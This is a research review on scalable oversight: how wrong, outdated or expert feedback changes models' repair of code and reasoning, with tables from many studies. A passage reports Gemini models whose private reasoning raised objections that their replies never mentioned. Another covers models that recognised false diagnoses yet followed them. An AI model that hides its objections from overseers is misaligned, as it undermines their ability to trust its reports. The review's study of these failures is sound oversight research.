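A wrong diagnosis should be more persuasive than a wrong line number because it gives the model a reason to look in the wrong place. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong diagnoses on 538 faulty Python programs. Each model received either a correct diagnosis or one that confidently blamed the wrong part of the program and told the model what to change there. The paper describes the diagnoses as written by people, but its appendix includes a prompt for generating them with access to the correct program.

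In one example, a program traced a path on a grid. It called a method "to_back", but the programmer had misspelt the method's name as "to_backt". The feedback wrongly placed the error in the code that handles right turns. The model rewrote that code and left the misspelling unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests after one revision, calculated from the paper's counts.

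| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8 | 58.2 |

The gap of 11 to 31 points combines the benefit of a correct diagnosis with the harm of a wrong one. The three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none on the same programs. The paper contradicts itself on whether the other two models did too.

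When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses gave the real cause, the models overwhelmingly answered no. The researchers conclude that models recognise bad instructions and obey them blindly, but "blindly" is too strong because every model still repaired more than half of the programs. Some models may have ignored the diagnosis, and others may have made the requested change and also fixed the real bug, but the study didn't count these cases separately.

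The wording of the diagnoses may also have widened the gap. The prompt for writing correct diagnoses suggested phrases such as "I noticed" and "I think", while the prompt for wrong ones required complete certainty and an explicit order. Models may therefore have followed the order even when their own analysis contradicted it, which is a different problem from being misled by a false explanation. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning.

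Repeated wrong advice kept programs broken. Jaiswal and colleagues took the programs that had failed more tests after the wrong diagnosis than before it, and had GPT-5.1 Codex write as many as five more wrong diagnoses for each. The models also saw a failing test each time, but they didn't become more likely to recover as the evidence built up. Most of the programs stayed broken even after five further rounds in which the models got only test results. All of these cases had already gone badly, and the experimenters never let the models start again from the original task, which might have fixed some of the programs.

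### Wrong suggestions to current agents

Newer models still do worse when given bad advice, even when they can run tests. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, beginning "I think", to tasks from six existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. For the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash was shown the correct fix and wrote a suggestion that named a wrong file, change or cause. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, each model was shown the right answer and wrote a one-sentence hint towards a wrong line of thought. The experimenters later gave the same model that hint without the answer.

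The suggestions came with the task, so the model had no failed answer of its own to revise. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the code contains a real error, and only the suggestion's detail about it is false. The table gives scores in percent without and with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 46.8 → 41.5 |
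| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 43.6 → 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 51.8 → 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 45.5 → 41.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 45.4 → 38.2 |

All five models did worse on all three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they lost between 9% and 21% of their original success, and Claude Opus 4.8, which started with the highest score, lost more than any of the Gemini models. The only gain in the study was Gemini 3.7 Flash's rise from 61.5% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Pro.

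Following bad advice did not always prevent a repair. When Wu and colleagues ordered two Gemini models to comply with every suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, the models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the problems, because they ran tests and corrected themselves. Agents may also follow bad advice only partly. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which gave coding agents a plausible but wrong cause for a bug, one agent applied a useless fix based on that cause, while another inspected the function it implicated but never adopted the explanation.

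Wu and colleagues used a judging model to mark where agents openly complied or disagreed. Agents disagreed mostly in successful runs and complied mostly in failed ones. In failed runs they usually complied early, while successful agents either objected at once or came to disagree as test results accumulated. Depending on the model, agents accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it in 54% to 89% of the cases where they complied, and complied reluctantly in 2% to 19%.

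AI agents don't always report the mistakes they detect. In simulated customer-service conversations, where the customer proposed an unhelpful step such as an upgrade to business class, the private reasoning of three Gemini models contained an objection in about 92% of cases. In 23% to 34% of those cases, the models' replies to the customer never mentioned it. If a model's replies contain no objection, an overseer therefore can't assume that its reasoning contained none.

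Warnings varied in how well they protected models from wrong suggestions. A general warning about misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% to 18% of its original score, but made no difference on SWE-bench Verified. Telling the model exactly which suggestion was wrong removed most of the harm in nearly every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, this specific warning raised the three Gemini models 5.5 to 6.2 points above their scores without any suggestion. This fits the idea that detail helps by narrowing the search, since a model told that a suggestion is wrong can rule it out.

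In these experiments, whoever wrote the false advice usually knew the right answer and meant to mislead. People who misdiagnose a bug make honest mistakes. Those mistakes may be easier to spot, or they may be more convincing because real symptoms suggested them, but none of these experiments measured the difference.

### Reports that were once true

Feedback can also become false because the answer has changed, as when an overseer comments on yesterday's draft and describes a real error that the model has since fixed. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) studied this with test reports on short Python programs. For 27 tasks with both a wrong and a correct program, the researchers asked two Qwen2.5 models to revise the correct one and allowed them to leave it unchanged. In some runs, the models received the failure report from the wrong program as if it described the correct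 one. The table shows how many of 135 revisions broke the program.

| What the model saw | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed test results for the current program | 5 | 4 |
| No test results | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a report | 2 | 17 |
| Failure report from the earlier program | 12 | 34 |

One program was supposed to encode text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier version had shifted letters by 12. After reading the old failure report, the 7B model changed the shift from 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were correct, but the failures it listed no longer happened.

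Outdated reports harmed the larger model's performance more, although it didn't repeat this mistake. It broke 34 programs with outdated reports, 17 with neutral text and 4 with current results. The result for neutral text suggests that some of the damage came from simply having extra text to read. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference between outdated reports and neutral text could be due to chance, but the difference between outdated reports and current results remains statistically significant.

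This comparison used only programs that were already correct, so it measures whether revision broke them, not whether outdated reports hinder repair. In a separate experiment, the 7B model had to revise wrong programs three times. By the end, 66.0% were correct with detailed but outdated reports, 69.3% with current reports and 70.7% with no reports, so the outdated reports made little difference there.

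This kind of false feedback is unusually easy to filter out, because software can attach a fingerprint of the code to each report and discard the report if the code has changed. Gao and colleagues confirmed that this check would have caught the outdated report in all 46 broken programs.

### Wrong diagnoses that still helped

The main evidence that models can still make the right repair after feedback with false detail comes from Do and colleagues, who had models play students with a wrong answer. Two Llama models did better when told the wrong misconception than when told only that their answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 91% of the time after the true diagnosis, 89% after the wrong one and 73% after being told only that it was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B did so 73%, 68% and 59% of the time. The order was the same on a set of real multiple-choice questions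 from schools.

GPT-OSS-120B wrote the diagnoses, and it took each wrong misconception from the same area of mathematics as the true one. A wrong diagnosis may therefore have been partly true, since it could still point the model playing the student to the relevant topic. That model may also have been unlikely to change its answer after a complaint with no explanation, whereas any explanation, even a false one, led it to rework the problem. If it then solved the whole problem again, the false diagnosis could not limit it to revising the wrong step. A model patching a long program is more likely to change only the part that the feedback identifies.

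This is also the only one of these experiments that directly compared a wrong diagnosis with a bare complaint about an answer, and the errors were not the models' own.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that wrong hints did less harm in advanced mathematics than in mid-level mathematics and some logic tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't predict how much harm a wrong hint does. Wrong hints lowered accuracy further when they were equations the model had to work out rather than plain answers, and models mentioned equation hints more often in their reasoning. Models often acknowledged correct plain-answer hints less than 10% of the time, even though these hints improved their accuracy, so a model may have used an overseer's advice even if its written explanation doesn't mention it.

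## What an overseer must know to give useful feedback

An overseer should add only the detail they can get right, because false detail can do harm, and each kind of feedback requires different knowledge. A passenger who remembers only that the car trip took longer than 2 hours 40 minutes knows enough to make a bare complaint that 45 km/h is too high, because driving 120 km at that speed would take exactly 2 hours 40 minutes. To point to the faulty line, the passenger would have to follow the model's working, and to diagnose the error they would have to understand why the time spent at each speed matters. A full correction requires only the right answer, which could come from an answer key.

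On one view, an overseer only has to detect errors. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a capable model may find the cause of an error once told that one exists. The opposing view is that the overseer must understand the work nearly as well as the model that did it, because people who couldn't have done the work won't notice a plausible error in it, and their guesses about its cause may mislead the model.

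Overseers can correct some errors without expertise, because they know what they meant to ask. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019) studied a system that translated questions about people's emails and careers into formal search commands. The system first restated its reading of each question in plain words. In one example, the user wanted to know how many jobs Brad had held before a certain date, and the system proposed to look up those jobs. The user replied that they also wanted a count. A user can make this kind of correction without knowing the answer or the formal language. Training on the content of such corrections, for up to 1,700 questions, improved the system more than training only on the fact that its reading was wrong. Errors of fact or reasoning are harder for users to correct, because knowing what they meant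 doesn't help them find those errors.

### Programmers correcting GPT-4

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, ran the main experiment with human overseers. They recruited 16 experienced programmers and showed them 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Two programmers commented on each program, and GPT-4 also wrote two comments on each. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from every comment. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests.

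| Difficulty of the problem | GPT-4's feedback | Programmers' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

The programmers' feedback was about 1.5 times as effective as GPT-4's on introductory problems and four times as effective on competition problems, though most repairs of the hardest programs still failed. Only two of the 80 human comments contained code or pseudocode, so copied code can't explain the difference.

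Accuracy may explain most of the gap between the repair rates with human feedback (52.6%) and with GPT-4's (33.3%). On a quick reading, Olausson and colleagues found 7 of the 80 human comments and 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be inaccurate. If inaccurate comments never led to a repair, accurate comments succeeded 58% of the time when a programmer wrote them (52.6 / 0.91) and 56% when GPT-4 did (33.3 / 0.60). If some inaccurate comments did lead to repairs, the accurate human comments must also have been better than GPT-4's accurate ones.

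Among the comments that seemed accurate, 29% of the programmers' and 27% of GPT-4's suggested larger changes, such as a different algorithm. These rates are close, although Olausson and colleagues also credit the programmers with making such suggestions. The programmers differed more clearly from GPT-4 in expressing doubt, which they did in seven comments and GPT-4 never did.

The programmers knew that every program had failed, which overseers often don't know. The experiment also didn't compare their feedback with simply telling the model that its program was wrong, or with fresh attempts at the same 40 problems. Another part of the study compared repair with fresh attempts, but only using GPT-4's own feedback. GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once as when it made 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times,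 it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh attempts. GPT-4's feedback therefore helped little or not at all compared with using the same budget of attempts to start afresh. Feedback from a stronger model helped more. When GPT-4 advised GPT-3.5, for example, repair beat GPT-3.5's fresh attempts at every budget.

The models in the study, including a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, have long been superseded. A current model probably explains its failures better, so programmers' feedback might add less now. In RECODE-H, people's comments helped GPT-5 less than comments from o4-mini did, but o4-mini could see the original code.

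### The same overseer with and without the solution

Programmers differ from GPT-4 in many ways, so their results can't show how much the overseer's knowledge matters by itself. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating that effect by having a simulated overseer, GPT-4o-mini, comment on the same faulty programs with and without access to the correct solution. The tests covered 572 programs and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

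The "minimal" feedback was a fixed message such as "The code is wrong. Please fix it." For "skilled" feedback, GPT-4o-mini read the faulty program and suggested improvements without seeing the solution. For "expert" feedback, it saw both the faulty program and the solution. The table gives the percentage of programs repaired in one attempt, averaged over the five models. HumanEval contains short, self-contained tasks, and the other two sets come from real projects.

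| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Skilled | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Expert | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Compiler messages | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Test results | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |

GPT-4o-mini's comments were 14.1 points more effective when it could see the solution. Without it, they were less effective than the fixed message on average across all five models. In one case, a program called a function with too many arguments. The skilled feedback discussed several other issues, including how the program imported encryption keys, and the model wrote a more complicated program that still passed the wrong number of arguments. The expert feedback identified the faulty call, and the model fixed it.

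The apparent tie between skilled and minimal feedback on SWE-bench Verified isn't stable. Dai and colleagues also ran a version with three rounds of feedback, and there minimal feedback did better than skilled feedback. After the first round, the five models averaged 39.5% with skilled feedback and 44.8% with minimal feedback. After the third, they averaged 43.4% with skilled feedback, 49.4% with minimal feedback and 67.5% with expert feedback.

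GPT-4o-mini was generally weaker than the models it advised, so its position resembles that of a person overseeing a more capable model. If it had not been given the solution, its most useful feedback would have been to say only that a program was wrong. However, the tested models had not written the programs themselves, and many of the errors were planted.

### Simulated novices and experts

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) varied the overseer's expertise and the available test results. GPT-4o played either a novice, who mostly restated the compiler and test output in words, or an expert, who compared the program with a correct one. The models being tested had up to ten rounds on each of 1,140 Python problems and always received compiler messages. For three of the 17 main models, the table gives the percentage of problems each solved.

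| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| Novice's comments | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| Some test results | 60.5 | 56.2 | 37.7 |
| All test results | 67.6 | 64.8 | 37.5 |
| All test results and novice's comments | 69.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Expert's comments | 82.3 | 86.7 | 82.8 |

Without test results, the novice's comments added nothing. The programs seem to have nearly always compiled, so the novice had no error to report and no way to discover one. The result therefore doesn't show that bare complaints are useless.

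When given test results, the novice helped DeepSeek-Coder, the weakest of these models, most. DeepSeek-Coder gained almost nothing from the raw results but 10.7 points when the novice explained them, while GPT-4o gained 2.0. Han and colleagues conclude that stronger models can work out a repair from the raw results. But a real novice might not have helped DeepSeek-Coder as much, because GPT-4o played the novice. It is a far better programmer than DeepSeek-Coder and may not have hidden all its knowledge.

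The expert's comments led to far more repaired programs than a full set of tests did. Han and colleagues checked that the comments didn't reveal the reference code, but a comment can still describe the whole fix in words. The main comparisons in both benchmarks also lack fresh attempts as a control.

### How many errors people notice

An overseer can't point out an error they haven't noticed. People without expertise agreed almost perfectly on the first wrong step in solutions to the simple puzzles that Tyen and colleagues used, but they are worse at finding errors even in school mathematics when the solution is a block of text.

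In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates who had taken a mathematics course beyond high school check solutions to grade-school math problems. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and identified the wrong step with 66.1% accuracy. When the same reasoning appeared as a diagram they could step through, the figures rose to 85.6% and 85.2%, and the students took no longer.

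Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so even the students with diagrams accepted too many errors. They could presumably have solved these problems themselves, which suggests that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to catch every mistake in a solution.

Experts also miss errors when an AI system's judgement is plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the ratings that experimenters had deliberately made wrong and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of errors that shifted a rating by two points and 55% of those that shifted it by four. If a fifth of ratings were wrong and experts disagreed at these rates, only about half of their complaints would be justified (0.2 × 0.44 justified against 0.8 × 0.10 unjustified). By the earlier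 break-even calculation, that share is too low for feedback to help the chemistry model but more than high enough to help Qwen3-8B when it has room to reason.

The errors that remain after training may be getting harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents trained under human supervision will tend to make errors that people don't spot, since reviewers can only train out the ones they notice. AI agents also produce research in larger volumes, which pressures reviewers to read quickly. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the argument gives a reason to doubt that an overseer can always at least detect errors.

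### How the model shows its work

The format of a model's explanation also affects whether people's feedback leads to a repair. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain its wrong answers to reading questions in five formats. People who knew the right answer located the error in each explanation, described it and suggested an edit without giving the answer away. The model then revised the explanation and answered again using only the revised version.

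On general reading questions, feedback repaired between 29.7% and 38.6% of the answers, depending on its format. On medical questions, where the overseers worked in healthcare, it repaired between 8.7% and 20.4%. Feedback written as a plan of fixed operations, such as extracting a sentence or identifying a person, worked best for the general questions and worst for the medical ones. One healthcare worker objected that a study of vitamin D had no control group, which is easy to write in free-text notes but hard to express as fixed operations.

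People found quoted sentences the easiest format to comment on, but that format led to the fewest repairs on the general questions. They could easily see that something was missing from the quotations, but not how the model had reasoned. How easy feedback is to write is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work. The low repair rates also show that, at least with a model this old, knowing the answer is not enough to get errors repaired when the overseer has to withhold it.

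### What people write to chatbots

Outside experiments, people often don't explain what a model got wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 conversations with chatbots. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases and asked for clarification in 24. They said the model was wrong in only 31 cases, and in 13 of those they gave no further information. The remaining nine were praise. People also give no feedback on many errors. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback.

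Estimates of how common feedback is depend on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) automatically classified 17% of follow-up messages in a large collection of conversations as negative and 1% as positive. Some of the negative messages were unjustified, such as complaints after a model had rightly refused a request.

A better model might be able to work out most of what these messages contain on its own. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model answer requests where users had been dissatisfied, once from scratch and once after seeing the old answer and the user's feedback. An automatic scorer that saw the feedback rated the answer that used it higher in 48% of cases, so the two did about equally well. Without the feedback, the scorer rated that answer higher in only 19%. However, automatic scorers can miss real repairs, as Don-Yehiya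 and colleagues found with planted errors, and many of these users wanted a different answer rather than a more correct one.

Beginners who direct code models have trouble supplying the information the models need. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The prompts failed mainly because they left out facts the model needed, and better wording made little difference. The same prompts remained difficult for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model than the students had used. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports that students kept adding detail to a failed prompt when they would have done better to start again.

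More training doesn't necessarily change these habits. In *Interactions with Prompt Problems* (2024), 36 graduate students in computer science used ChatGPT for programming tasks, and 15 shared their conversations. When the code failed, they tended to ask the model to fix it instead of looking for the cause. They could probably have diagnosed at least some of these errors, so people may know more than their feedback shows. With a current model, asking for a fix and pasting in the error message may be a sensible way to save effort.

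### Tests and reference answers

Test results can replace some of an overseer's expertise. In FeedbackEval, models repaired more programs with test results than with the fixed complaint, and far more than with the skilled comments, though fewer than with the expert ones. Compiler messages led to fewer repairs than the complaint, perhaps because they drew attention to unused variables and style when the real error was in the logic.

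Whoever writes the tests must know what the program should do. In ConvCodeWorld, using all of the tests instead of only some raised GPT-4o's success by 7.1 points. An overseer who relies on tests may also miss errors the tests don't cover. In Jha's study, 43% of the failed programs had passed every test that a user would see.

A reference answer lets an overseer detect errors without being able to solve the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer will explain them accurately. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gave a model the right answers to a mock statistics exam and had it comment on the work of 70 students. Of its 2,389 comments, 167 (7.0%) contained errors, and only 13 of the 38 tasks had no faulty comments. In one case, the model rejected "0.30 Euro" because the reference answer was 30 cents. The method also requires that somebody has already solved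 the problem, which rules out much of the work for which people most want a stronger model.

### Questions in place of verdicts

An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to answer small questions about it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used this idea to help non-experts specify a website. A model splits the project into small decisions, and for each one the user chooses or ranks options, or replies that they don't know or don't care. The model adjusts its later questions to the answers, then writes a full list of requirements.

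The study scored each list by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met.

| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini's relative gain when it used multiple-choice questions instead of free conversation, which had made Gemini's list worse than asking nothing. Multiple-choice questions improved Claude's result by only 2.1 points over asking nothing. Free conversation may have done badly because users had to think of the relevant details themselves, without answer options to remind them.

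Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and could see the full list of intended requirements, so it could answer questions that a real beginner might never have considered. The questions also came before the work began, so the study shows how to prevent misunderstandings rather than repair errors. The same approach might work afterwards. A model could ask whether its program should count repeated values twice, and a user who knows what they want could answer without reading the code. But a user's choices about website features won't reveal that an encryption routine is insecure.

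### AI help in finding errors

Another model can search for errors and leave the overseer to check its findings. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). The checker also found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the experimenters had inserted, and did better on formulas than on text. The overseer still needs to know the subject to check a flagged mistake.

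Different models miss different errors, so combining them finds more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. The study didn't count false alarms, which would also add up as an overseer combined more systems. An overseer who passed every report on to the author model would also give it these false complaints.

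A person can also concentrate on the errors that AI systems are less likely to catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught the error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections but made only one fix across the three experiments. The agents often found causes by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. This supports the view that detecting errors is enough if someone else can diagnose them, although checking the results took scientific knowledge. The person also made mistakes, and once gave a measurement setting that was wrong by a factor of ten, which the agents caught.
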